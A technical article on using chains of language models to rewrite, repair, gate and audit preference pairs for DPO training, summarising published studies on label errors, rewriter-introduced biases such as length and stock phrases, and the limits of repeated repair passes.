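# Using language models to rewrite, repair and check preference data, with a separate audit model

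## Preference data and the pipeline for correcting it

Preference data are comparisons that developers use to teach a language model how to behave. Each preference pair holds a prompt, a better response (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response). People used to judge most of the pairs, but models now judge many of them and write many of the responses. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families and found that developers mostly explain how they train on preference data but give few details of how they filter them.

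Filtering matters because the public datasets contain many faulty pairs. A chain of models can correct them at scale. A rewriter turns an existing response into a new one meant to meet a written standard. If the new response fails a check, another model tries to fix it in a repair pass. A quality-control (QC) model then determines whether the pair enters the dataset. An audit model, which had no part in the earlier work, measures the defects that remain. A defect is any failure of a pair to meet the written standard, including having the chosen and rejected responses in the wrong order.

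### How a pair trains a model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without first building a separate reward model to score responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical account of paired comparisons. It gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*), and takes the probability that a judge prefers the first of two responses to be σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). They then show that the model in training can express the score itself, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves this loss:

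$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log\sigma(m)\bigr],\qquad m=s(y_w)-s(y_l),\qquad s(y)=\beta\,\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

𝒟 is the dataset, and 𝔼 is the average over its pairs. *x* is the prompt, *y_w* is the chosen response, and *y_l* is the rejected one. *s*(*y*) is the model's own score for a response, and the margin is *m* = *s*(*y_w*) − *s*(*y_l*). π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, assigns to response *y* given prompt *x*. π_ref is the same probability under a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. The positive constant β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

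At the start, the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by widening the margin, which means making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The formula doesn't measure whether either response is good. If both responses make the same false claim, any reward for that claim cancels out.

Features that differ between the chosen and rejected responses do not cancel. Take any feature *g* of a response, such as its length or the number of apologies in it, and suppose the model's score for a response shifts by *a* times *g*. The margin then shifts by *a*·Δ*g*, where Δ*g* is the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's. At the start of training, the slope of the loss with respect to *a* is −½ times the average of Δ*g* over the dataset. So training increases *a* whenever chosen responses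 have more of the feature on average, whether or not any judge cared about it. This is a problem when a correction pipeline rewrites only the chosen responses, because the rewriter's habits are repeated across thousands of them and training can reinforce those habits.

Inverted pairs do a different kind of damage because the gradient weights each pair by σ(−margin), which gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks differently from the label. Suppose the model already favours the truly better response by a margin of 2. The pair gets a weight of about 0.12 if the label is correct, but about 0.88, roughly seven times as much, if the label is inverted.

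### What audits of existing data have found

Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset has been used to train more than 200 models. Crowdworkers built it by talking to a model. For the helpful part, they asked for advice and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, without a definition of harm.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the harmless part by hand. They developed categories from 400 conversations, then applied them to a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen conversations. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or did not understand it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful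 and had been chosen only because the alternative was worse.

These shares are more reliable than the individual labels behind them. The researchers labelled each conversation once themselves, and when they relabelled 400 of them, the two sets of labels agreed moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The totals barely changed, with 184 conversations labelled unhelpful in one pass and 183 in the other, and 162 and 170 labelled harmful.

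How many of these pairs are wrong is also debatable. A pair that ranks a harmful response above a more harmful one is in the correct order and follows the crowdworkers' instructions. It is defective only if the chosen response is required to be safe. The failed responses are a clearer problem, because they give the chosen side a systematic trait of the kind DPO picks up. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 on the full dataset, the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs on a safety test, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone.

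Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied a stricter standard in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They had GPT-4o-mini classify every response in two safety datasets and kept a pair only if the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where "chosen" means only the safer of the two, 82.2% of chosen responses were unsafe. In the single-turn part of the Helpful and Harmless data, 87.2% of rejected responses were safe, mostly because that dataset also judges helpfulness, so a safe response can be rejected for being unhelpful. Both percentages depend on how one small model applied a safety policy.

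In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched the dataset's held-out test split specifically for inverted pairs, which neither study above did. They showed a model similar pairs as worked examples, measured how much these changed its confidence in the recorded label, and flagged pairs with large changes in either direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged 191 of 450 flagged pairs to be errors. This is weak evidence about the error rate of the whole split, because the method selected pairs that looked wrong. The judgments are also uncertain, since three arbitrator models all agreed on only 48% of the pairs.

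Human rechecking supports the same conclusion. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) had annotators recheck the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the original labels, and found significantly more mislabelled pairs in the suspect group. In the suspect pairs from the search for length bias, the chosen responses often contained factual errors that the rejected ones avoided. In those from the search for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, the chosen responses were full of apologies and personal remarks.

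### From self-revision to four stages

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise its own response to a provocative prompt under one of 16 written principles, and then revise the response. They did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts and trained a model on the revisions. Separately, a model judged which of two responses better fitted a principle, producing preference pairs without human labels for harm.

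"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports findings that are still relevant to newer pipelines. One model wrote responses, criticised them and revised them over several rounds, and training used the revisions from every round. The first revision removed most of the harmful content, and later revisions made smaller improvements. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. For large models, skipping the criticism made little difference. Scores for helpfulness alone fell as the number of revisions increased.

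The four-stage pipeline separates these jobs and adds a gate and a measurement. It takes a set of preference pairs, a written standard and a limit on repair attempts, and runs as follows.

1. Rewrite. The rewriter sees the prompt, the response that needs changing and the standard. It returns a new response, which then goes through a check. Pairs that pass move to step 3; failures move to step 2 with a note of the fault. The log keeps the old text, the new text and the name of the model.
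2. Repair. A repair model sees the prompt, the failed response, the standard and the note. It returns a fixed response, which goes through the check again. A pair that still fails at the limit leaves the chain, either for deletion or for a person to read. The log keeps each attempt and each fault.
3. Accept or reject. The QC model sees the prompt, both responses and the standard, and returns a verdict with a reason. Accepted pairs enter the dataset. Rejected pairs go into a separate store, so that somebody can later count the sound ones among them.
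4. Audit. The audit model sees a random sample of accepted pairs and the standard, and returns a verdict on each with the type of defect. No pair changes. The log keeps the sample size, the verdicts and the version of the dataset.

Published systems give some support for these details. In *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* (2026), a reviewer model picks a fault from a fixed list and a revisor model receives a suggested fix for it, though the text being repaired is the prompt and its answer options. *TOUMAII* (2026), a preference dataset for models that call software tools, is a useful example for the log because it reports how many rows each cleaning rule removed in reducing 9,648,704 candidate pairs to 4,515,503.

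The last two models are also not shown the repair history, because it may make them more lenient. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested three models as checkers of worked solutions. It included both correct and incorrect solutions, since a checker that raises fewer false alarms may be more discerning or just more reluctant to flag anything. Seeing earlier audits and repairs made the checkers more reluctant. Worked solutions are not preference pairs, so the result may not carry over, but withholding the history has no drawback.

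### One pair through the chain

In an invented example, a user writes that antibiotics kill the flu virus and asks how many days to take some leftover amoxicillin. The chosen response agrees warmly and suggests seven days. The rejected response reads, in full, "Antibiotics do nothing against flu. Ask a pharmacist." An annotator preferred the friendlier response. The written standard requires the chosen response to correct any false claim in the prompt and the rejected response to break the standard in some way.

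The rewriter replaces the chosen response with one explaining that flu is viral and amoxicillin will not help, but the new response also says that finishing the leftover pills would do no harm. The check flags the response for encouraging needless use of an antibiotic. The repair model cuts that sentence and adds advice to return the pills to a pharmacy. The pair now contains a clear, correct, courteous response and a curt one, and the QC model accepts it.

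If the pair is in the audit model's sample, the audit model should flag it. Both responses now correct the false claim. They differ in length and warmth, so DPO trains the model on those differences. Moving the original flattering answer into the rejected slot would have been a better correction. Every stage had improved or approved a response, but the defect was in how the two responses differed.

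### Checks that change the data and checks that measure them

The audit model leaves this pair in place because its verdicts are used only to describe the dataset, while the QC model's verdicts are used to change it. The same model with the same instructions could do either job, depending on how its verdicts are used.

Suppose a pipeline accepts 100,000 pairs, and a faultless auditor finds 50 defective pairs in a random sample of 1,000. Deleting those 50 leaves about 4,950 defective pairs among the 99,000 that weren't sampled, so the dataset's defect rate is still about 5%. If the team instead keeps revising the rewriter's instructions and rerunning the pipeline until the measured rate looks good, the audit becomes another filter, and an imperfect audit model will favour versions whose defects it misses.

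Song and colleagues built a check of the first sort for training data. It swaps the two responses of an inverted pair or deletes the pair, but it spares unusual prompts from deletion. For the second sort, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) gives a small, clear example from grammar correction. Three model judges labelled the pairs, and the pipeline kept only those with a unanimous vote. Four people then compared 50 kept pairs with 50 discarded ones. Where the people reached a consensus, they agreed with the models' label on 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones. The filter selected better labels, but more than a fifth of the kept labels that could be checked against a human consensus went against it. Seeing both results required sampling both the kept and the discarded pairs.

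Some checks could serve either to correct the data or to measure its error rate. For *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, two models reviewed each item, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%. Such an inspection gives an error rate for the finished benchmark only if the inspectors report the errors they found before anyone acts on them.

### The nearest published examples

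Searches of the preprint literature in late 2026 found no published preference dataset that runs all four stages and reports a count for each, though datasets that run some of the stages are common. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists in Islamic thought took the rewriter's role, writing or editing the preferred responses, and ratings from the model Gemma3-27B flagged items for another look. A language model then edited and translated the text after that review, which is risky because the review could not catch problems introduced by this last step.

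The closest example is PersonaKnob, a set of 1,551 items that Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built in *Dual Optimal* to train models that are candid with users without being cold. Each item has one good response and several bad ones, each meant to fail on exactly one trait. Three large models took turns at random writing the material, and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano checked it. Material that failed was regenerated from scratch rather than rewritten or repaired. Four graduate students then accepted or rejected the remaining items. Finally, GLM-5-Turbo, which had no other role in the project, and a separate student each audited a random sample of accepted items.

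| Defect in accepted items | Rate by audit model | Rate by human auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic or contradictory scenario | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| Good response distorts the scenario | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| Bad response gives a weak contrast | 8.8% | 4.9% |

The human figures sum to 10.8% and the audit model's to 21.8%, which are upper limits on the share of items with any defect. Wang and colleagues prefer the human figures because the model flagged more items on all nine criteria, which they take to mean that it is over-sensitive. They may be right, but a student who overlooked defects would produce the same pattern, and only a third reading of the disputed items could show which explanation is correct. The account of the audit also gives no sample size, so the precision of both sets of figures is unknown.

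The counts for the earlier stages are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues write that the two filters together removed 8.8% of items. But the students passed 91.2% of the 1,700 items they reviewed, so their rejections alone account for the 8.8%, and the total omits the items that GPT-4.1-nano sent back.

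## Rewriting the responses

A rewriter can change a few words of a response or replace all of it. It can rewrite the chosen response, the rejected one or both, working from a one-line instruction, a written critique or the source material behind the response. These choices determine how the two responses differ, and so what a model learns from them under DPO.

### Light edits and fresh answers

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested whether small changes make better training pairs than large ones. They took answers from the model they wanted to improve, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had the stronger GPT-4-turbo revise each one. They used the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. The prompt told GPT-4-turbo to act as a teacher making a student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging,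 while copying everything that needed no correction. They called the method Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR).

In one example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, a user provides a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two in one place and three in another. The revision corrects the count but also adds a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", probably because the prompt asked for a more engaging answer. Even a light edit can therefore include changes that don't correct errors. They discarded revisions that broke the required format or changed the length too much, which left about 29,000 pairs from 32,000 prompts.

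They built three other datasets from the same prompts for comparison. In the first, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two answers from Llama. The second used existing rankings of answers from other models, most of them weaker than Llama. In the third, a stronger model wrote a new answer without seeing Llama's, and that answer became the chosen response.

The team trained Llama on each dataset with several methods, including DPO and a new one called APO-zero. DPO can widen the margin while making both responses less probable. APO-zero pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately. With *s*(*y*) as the model's own score for a response, as in the DPO formula, its loss is:

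$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma\bigl(s(y_w)\bigr)+\sigma\bigl(s(y_l)\bigr)$$

The table gives the change in Llama's score, in percentage points, on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at about 41% on both.

| Source of the chosen response | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
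| CLAIR revision | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Better of two Llama answers | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Better of two answers from other models | +1.10 | +4.30 | +0.80 | +4.65 |
| Stronger model's fresh answer | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

CLAIR's advantage over judge-ranked pairs is less certain than the headline gain of 7.65 points suggests. It depends on training with APO-zero. With DPO, the judge-ranked Llama answers did much better on the June questions and about equally well on the August ones. Each figure also comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by its score on the test. Averaged over all 18, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.93 points on the June questions, and CLAIR with DPO lost 1.68. The June version has 988 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a three-point lead could be partly luck.

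The evidence against fresh answers is stronger. Llama got worse when DPO contrasted them with its own answers, but improved by 2.45 points in June and 5.05 in August when the team fine-tuned it to imitate them. So the fresh answers were good enough to learn from, and the contrast caused the harm. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the harm to the many differences between a fresh answer and Llama's that have little to do with quality. The two responses in those pairs shared 24% of their combined vocabulary on average, compared with 43% in the CLAIR pairs. The judge-ranked pairs, which each contained two Llama answers, shared 39%, which may be why their results were so close to CLAIR's.

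### Rewriting in a loop

CLAIR revises each answer once. Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Refine-n-Judge*, kept rewriting for as long as a judge saw an improvement. One model did both jobs:

1. It criticised the current answer for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance.
2. It wrote a new version using the criticism.
3. It compared the two versions, in an order that varied to reduce any bias towards the first or second position.
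4. If it preferred the new version, the loop started again from there. If not, the loop stopped and kept the old version. The limit was ten rounds.

Cayir and colleagues ran this on 78,000 examples from an instruction dataset, and most answers were refined only once or twice. The successive versions of each answer can supply preference pairs, but the researchers trained their models only to imitate the final versions, so their results don't show how well DPO would work on the pairs.

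The labels in such a chain get less reliable towards its end. When the team repeated each comparison ten times in random order, the judge always preferred the first rewrite to the original. Its consistency fell to 80% within four refinements and was close to 50% at the stopping point, so a pair made from the final version and the discarded attempt would have an almost random label. Pairing the original with the final version is safer.

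The win rates that Cayir and colleagues report are shares of comparisons in which a language model preferred one text to another. GPT-4 preferred the loop's answers to the best of ten fresh answers 98.4% of the time. Four judge models compared models trained on the refined data with models trained on the original data, and preferred the former in 61.6% to 72.1% of cases. (The abstract gives a figure of over 74%, which none of these results reaches.)

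None of these rates measures the number of errors corrected. The clearest test with right and wrong answers was making acronyms from titles, where the loop reached 81.2% accuracy and fresh answers reached 74.8%. This 6.4-point gain is useful, but much smaller than a 98.4% win rate might suggest.

The comparison step seems to help. Without it, answers grew longer and later versions were often no better than earlier ones, so repeated editing can undo its own improvements. When the comparison step was included, the loop also shortened deliberately wordy answers by 52% on average.

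### What the rewriter works from

In these two methods, models write all the criticism and make all the edits. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected both from people for *HelpSteer3*, mainly to train models that give feedback and edit responses. Three to five annotators each wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on each response, and the team kept the three whose ratings agreed most. Other annotators then edited the response to follow that feedback, producing 14,461 edited responses.

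The team left out responses that most annotators rated perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to improve, and responses that most rated not helpful, because they needed rewriting from scratch. A correction pipeline could use the same rule to decide which responses to edit and which to regenerate.

The human edits barely changed the length of most responses. General responses grew by 34 characters on average, while science and multilingual ones became slightly shorter. Coding responses grew by 782 characters, probably because editors added comments and handled more cases.

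When a 70-billion-parameter model criticised and edited its own answers, the results differed from those of models trained on the human feedback and edits. This experiment improved answers to test prompts rather than building a dataset.

| Version of the answers | Average length (characters) | Score on hard prompts (Arena Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2,200 | 85.0 |
| Model's own feedback and edits | 3,587 | 84.6 |
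| Feedback and edits from trained models | 2,614 | 87.0 |

The model's own feedback was four to five times as long as the trained model's and often included requests for more detail, which helps explain the longer answers. The scores have margins of error of about 1.5 points, so the benefit of the trained models on hard prompts is likely but not certain.

Feedback helped mostly on hard prompts. An editing model trained without it scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, against 86.4 for a comparable model trained with it, but did slightly better on a benchmark of easy prompts. The Constitutional AI paper found that skipping the criticism made little difference for large models, perhaps because removing harmful content is an easier edit than fixing a complicated technical answer.

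An early version of the trained editor also returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to copy, because human edits keep most of the original words. A pipeline can detect unchanged answers with little compute by comparing the old and new text before any other check.

A rewriter can also receive the facts behind a response. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied the messages that AI agents send to users after finishing a task in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*. A reply failed if it was in the wrong language, did not answer the request or relied on things the user had never seen, such as a file name from the agent's notes. Repairing these replies works in the same way as a rewriting stage, although they are not preference data.

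The researchers gave another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the request, the reply, the full record of the agent's work and a list of requirements. Rewriting each reply once cut the failure rate from 0.52 to 0.36 across 256 replies, as judged by a model playing the user. When five people judged a smaller set without knowing which version they were reading, the rate fell from 0.52 to 0.32. Factual errors and omissions also fell, from 1.41 to 1.13 per reply. Because the rewriter had the record, it could replace obscure labels with what they referred to. In one reply, it changed the name of a software command to "the file-viewing tool".

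Much of this gain may come from the requirements themselves. When the original agents received the same requirements just before replying, their failure rate was 0.43, and they made slightly fewer errors and omissions than the rewriter. Telling them only that the user had not seen their work barely helped; their failure rate was 0.50. A pipeline that generates its own responses could therefore give the model the requirements before it replies and leave fewer defects for the rewriter.

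A standard can also encourage invention if it asks for material the rewriter does not have. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated website owners who repeatedly rewrite their pages to rank higher in an AI search system. They instructed the rewriter, GPT-5.4-mini, to keep all factual claims and invent nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from another family, then compared 3,472 accepted rewrites with the versions they came from.

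| Result of the audit | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|
| Passed every check | 93.0% |
| Contained invented facts | 3.4% |
| Lost citations | 2.3% |
| Lost quotations | 2.1% |

Depending on the page, the rewriter's prompt could ask for expert quotations or references to studies while forbidding invented ones. If the original page had none, the rewriter could not follow both instructions. This conflict may have led it to invent some, but that is a guess, because Gao and colleagues do not say which instructions led to inventions. The same conflict would arise in preference data if a standard required citations and the rewriter had no sources. Letting the rewriter return "cannot fix" would give it an alternative to inventing them.

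The audit also compared each page only with its previous version. If one rewrite introduced a false claim and the next kept it, the later rewrite could pass.

### Which response to rewrite

CLAIR rewrites only the chosen response, so the rejected response stays typical of the model being trained. Other pipelines start with a good response and make a worse one.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, built preference pairs from replies that users had liked or disliked in a medical question-answering service. A model first identified the likely reason for each reaction. If the user liked the reply, a rewriter weakened its strengths, and the original became the chosen response. If the user disliked it, the rewriter fixed its weaknesses, and the original became the rejected response. The team also sampled new replies to use as some of the alternatives, and a judge model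 checked every pair.

In a sample of about 100 pairs of each kind, 92% of the pairs based on real user reactions were in the correct order, compared with 83% of fully synthetic pairs. Xu and colleagues conclude that real user signals are worth preserving. That is plausible, but with samples this small, the true difference could be from about 0 to 18 percentage points. The pairs based on user reactions also contain plenty of model-written text, so the comparison is weak evidence of how human writing compares with model writing.

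Rewriting can also bring back variety that earlier training removed. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that the diversity of OLMo-2-7B's answers was highest in the base model, before any training to follow instructions, and fell at every later stage. A pipeline that draws all its responses from the finished model therefore starts with the least diverse set of answers.

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) addressed this in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* with a method called ReDiPO. They sampled answers from the base model and the instruct model (the version trained to follow instructions), then had the instruct model rewrite the base model's answers. After filtering for safety and quality, they paired answers with similar quality scores and chose the one in each pair that added more variety. On three models, the number of distinct answers rose by 134%, 33% and 44% over the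 instruct versions, while scores on general benchmarks largely held up.

When the researchers removed parts of the method, they found that the gain came mainly from rewriting the base answers and selecting for variety. So a rewriter does not necessarily make answers more alike if it starts from varied ideas. Rewriting the base answers should also reduce differences in polish between the two sides, since the instruct model writes the final text of both.

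*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a more controlled design in which a model writes both sides of each preference pair. The chosen side is a set of answers that state the same facts in varied ways, and the rejected side is a set of near-repetitions. Both sides are meant to have the same factual content, so they should differ mainly in how varied the answers are, which is what training is supposed to teach.

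### How one-sided rewriting marks the chosen response

If a pipeline rewrites only the chosen responses, the rewriter's habits can strongly distinguish them from the rejected ones. In an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs of cooking advice, the written standard requires safe storage times, so the rewriter corrects the times in every chosen response. It also tends to end with an offer of further help, which appears in 70% of the chosen responses after rewriting but only 10% of the rejected ones.

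Let *g* equal 1 if a response ends with the offer and 0 otherwise. The average of Δ*g* is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the slope described earlier starts at −0.3 and training makes the offer more common.

The offer also gives away the label. Consider a rule that picks the response with the offer and tosses a coin if both or neither has one. Assuming that the offers on the two sides are independent, the outcomes are:

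| Who makes the offer | Share of pairs | Share the rule gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response only | 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% | 63% |
| Rejected response only | 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% | 0% |
| Both or neither | 34% | 17% |
| Total | 100% | 80% |

The rule identifies the chosen response in 80% of pairs without using any information about food. Training also rewards giving the correct storage time, and the two responses in every pair give different times. But the offer is much easier to learn, because it is the same few words each time, while the correct time varies by food.

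Real pipelines produce similar patterns. In the pairs that Xu and colleagues built from liked medical replies, the chosen response was longer in all 64 cases they checked, so length alone was enough to identify it. The chosen responses had an average length of 650, and the rejected ones 400. In *HelpSteer3*, a model told to edit its own answers sometimes began with a line such as "Here's the edited response:", which would make the chosen responses in a dataset easy to identify if it appeared in them.

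Llama's answers also grew by 966 characters after DPO on the CLAIR pairs and by 341 after DPO on the judge-ranked Llama answers. This fits the same explanation but does not prove it. With APO-zero, the growth on the CLAIR pairs was only 520 characters, so the training method matters too. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also do not report how much longer the revisions were than the originals.

The most direct remedy is to pass both responses through the same rewriter. In the cooking example, the rewriter would also rephrase each rejected response while keeping its wrong storage time. If 70% of the responses on both sides then ended with the offer, the average difference would be zero and the rule would do no better than chance. However, the rejected responses would no longer be typical of what the model in training writes. The rewriter might also correct the storage time by mistake, leaving two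 sound responses and nothing useful to learn from the pair, so a separate step should check that each rewritten rejected response still contains the error.

Light edits and length limits take less work. CLAIR uses both, and *CHASE* rejects any rewrite whose word count differs from the original's by more than 50%. But a limit on individual responses can still miss a consistent bias. If every chosen response in a dataset were 40% longer than its original, all of them would pass the *CHASE* limit. Measuring the average length difference across the dataset as well would reveal this bias.

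Another option is to balance the pairs, so that the chosen response is longer in about half of them and shorter in the rest. When Xu and colleagues balanced 1,456 pairs for a task about medical precautions, the reward model's average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 71.9%. Balancing by selecting existing pairs requires examples of both kinds. None of the 64 pairs from liked replies had a shorter chosen response, so the pipeline would have to generate new pairs to balance them.

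A simple classifier can test whether these measures have worked. It is trained to predict which response in a pair was chosen, using only surface features such as length, formatting and common opening and closing phrases. Accuracy well above 50% on pairs outside its training set means that these features predict the label. Some of that may be legitimate, since a complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one. But if accuracy rises sharply after rewriting, the rewriter has probably added a feature that distinguishes chosen from rejected responses. The test covers only the features given to the classifier, so it would miss subtler behaviour that the trained model inherits from the rewriter.

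## Repair by successive models

Models repair a failed response until it passes the check or reaches the limit on attempts. Each attempt can fix the fault, leave it in place or introduce a new one, and the relative rates of fixes and new faults determine how clean the data can get.

### The loop in practice

Two benchmarks document such loops in detail, although neither contains preference pairs. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use a fictional character's memories to work out what the character would do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 11,000 memories for 11 characters, and automated checks screened them for six defects, including a child narrator who reasons like an adult, clinical jargon in an account of a minor event, and a near-copy of another memory.

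When a memory failed, the model received the original prompt again with an added instruction about the fault, and rewrote only the faulty field. For example, if the narrator knew things that had not happened yet, the model wrote a new first-person narrative but kept the setting and summary. The model had up to three attempts to fix each fault.

| Outcome | Memories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first check | 8,991 | 81.7% |
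| Passed after automated rewriting | 1,935 | 17.6% |
| Went to human experts | 74 | 0.7% |

Of the 2,009 memories that failed at first, 1,935 (96%) later passed the checks, though the share that was actually sound may differ. Experts reviewed the 74 that failed every attempt, editing 71 and judging the other three sound as they were. They didn't review the 1,935, so their review can't show how many of those were also false alarms that a model rewrote unnecessarily.

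Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop for *POLAR-Bench*, which tests whether an AI agent protects a user's private information from other systems. Each sample has four texts: a source document, a privacy policy, a task and a set of prompts for an attacker. The check lists what is missing or wrong in each text. The repair model receives that list and changes only the texts that failed. To save time, the next check covers only the samples that failed the previous one. The log records the repair model, the hints it received and any repair that did not work.

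The number of items entering such a loop depends heavily on the checker. When Zheng and colleagues tried three judge models on the same attacker prompts, one accepted 80.0% and each of the other two accepted 91.7%. The strictest judge would send more than twice as many prompts for repair as either of the others, including any sound prompts it wrongly rejected.

Leaving the sound parts alone protects them from damage in a preference pair too. But as the antibiotics example showed, repairing one response can leave the pair with no useful contrast, so the check after a repair should cover the whole pair.

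### Patching a text or replacing it

Once the loop has identified the faulty text, the repair model can patch it or replace it. POLAR-Bench does both. For an attacker prompt, the model keeps the type of attack and adds the topics the prompt missed. For a source document, the model writes a new one from the underlying facts and is instructed not to merely patch a poor one.

Replacement is fairly safe for these documents because their facts are listed, and a program can search the new text for each one. Preference responses rarely come with such a list. A model that rewrites a whole medical answer to correct one dose could drop a useful warning, and a check of the dose alone wouldn't detect the omission.

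One of Zheng and colleagues' examples shows the risk of replacing a text after a false alarm. A report on a malware incident said that the incident was "classified as requiring manual review". The checking program searched for "requires manual review", did not find it and failed the document over this difference in grammar. The document contained the other 13 required details, but the loop responds to such failures by writing a new document, which could omit any of them.

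*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing patching with replacement. The benchmark draws on ten people's conversations with an AI companion and has 3,312 questions about these people, with answers and references to the supporting messages. A model that had not helped build the questions found content defects in 51.3% of them.

The main cause was that the team reworded the conversations late in construction, after writing many of the questions, and this altered some facts. A question might ask about a Tuesday when the message it cited now said Wednesday. A preference pipeline would have the same problem if it edited a prompt after a model had written the responses.

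Behnam and colleagues then made three rounds of changes and measured the defects after each. They first reclassified the questions, then repaired their wording against the cited messages, and finally replaced those that were still faulty.

| Defect | At first | After reclassification | After wording repair | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any content defect | 51.3% | 51.2% | 39.2% | 28.8% |
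| Answer lacks support | 31.6% | 32.1% | 26.1% | 18.1% |
| Question is badly formed | 35.6% | 34.9% | 24.2% | 17.5% |
| Wrong label for whether the question has an answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 10.7% | 4.9% |
| No cited message is evidence | 9.7% | 11.2% | 7.7% | 3.1% |

Reclassification changed only the categories, so the team did not expect it to reduce content defects. But the share of questions wrongly labeled as having or lacking an answer rose by 4.2 percentage points, an increase that the overall defect rate does not show. A team that tracks only the total defect rate could miss a step that introduces one type of defect while another type becomes rarer.

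At the end, 10.2% of the replaced questions were defective, compared with 30.3% of the reworded questions and 31.7% of the unchanged ones. This favours replacement, especially since the team used it on questions that earlier rounds had failed to fix. The comparison was not fair, though, because the team chose each question's treatment based on its faults.

The figure for unchanged questions is probably more important. Behnam and colleagues conclude that these questions account for most of the remaining defects, so a better repair model would make little difference unless more of the faulty questions reached it.

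The absolute rates may be too high. In another part of the benchmark, human readers confirmed a defect in only half to three quarters of the items the audit model flagged, depending on item type. The same bias probably affects every column of the table, so the fall from 51.3% to 28.8% is more trustworthy than either figure.

### Why more passes stop helping

A simple model with two rates shows why repeated repair reaches a limit. Suppose that every item goes through every pass, with no check to select the faulty ones. Each pass fixes a defective item with probability *f* and breaks a sound one with probability *b*. If *d*ₜ is the share of items that are defective after *t* passes, then:

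$$d_{t+1}=(1-f)\,d_t+b\,(1-d_t)$$

The first term is the defective items that the pass fails to fix, and the second is the sound items that it breaks. The share stops changing when the number of items fixed equals the number broken, which happens at:

$$d^*=\frac{b}{b+f}$$

Each pass multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − *f* − *b*. With *f* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.05, the limit is 7.7%, and each pass removes 65% of the remaining distance. The table shows this for two invented datasets, one that starts with many defects and one with few.

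| Passes | Dataset starting at 40% | Dataset starting at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Limit | 7.7% | 7.7% |

Most of the improvement in the poor dataset comes from the first two passes. The good dataset gets worse with every pass because it has few defects to fix, and a pass can damage the many items that were already sound. So whether a pass helps depends on the starting defect rate as well as the repair model.

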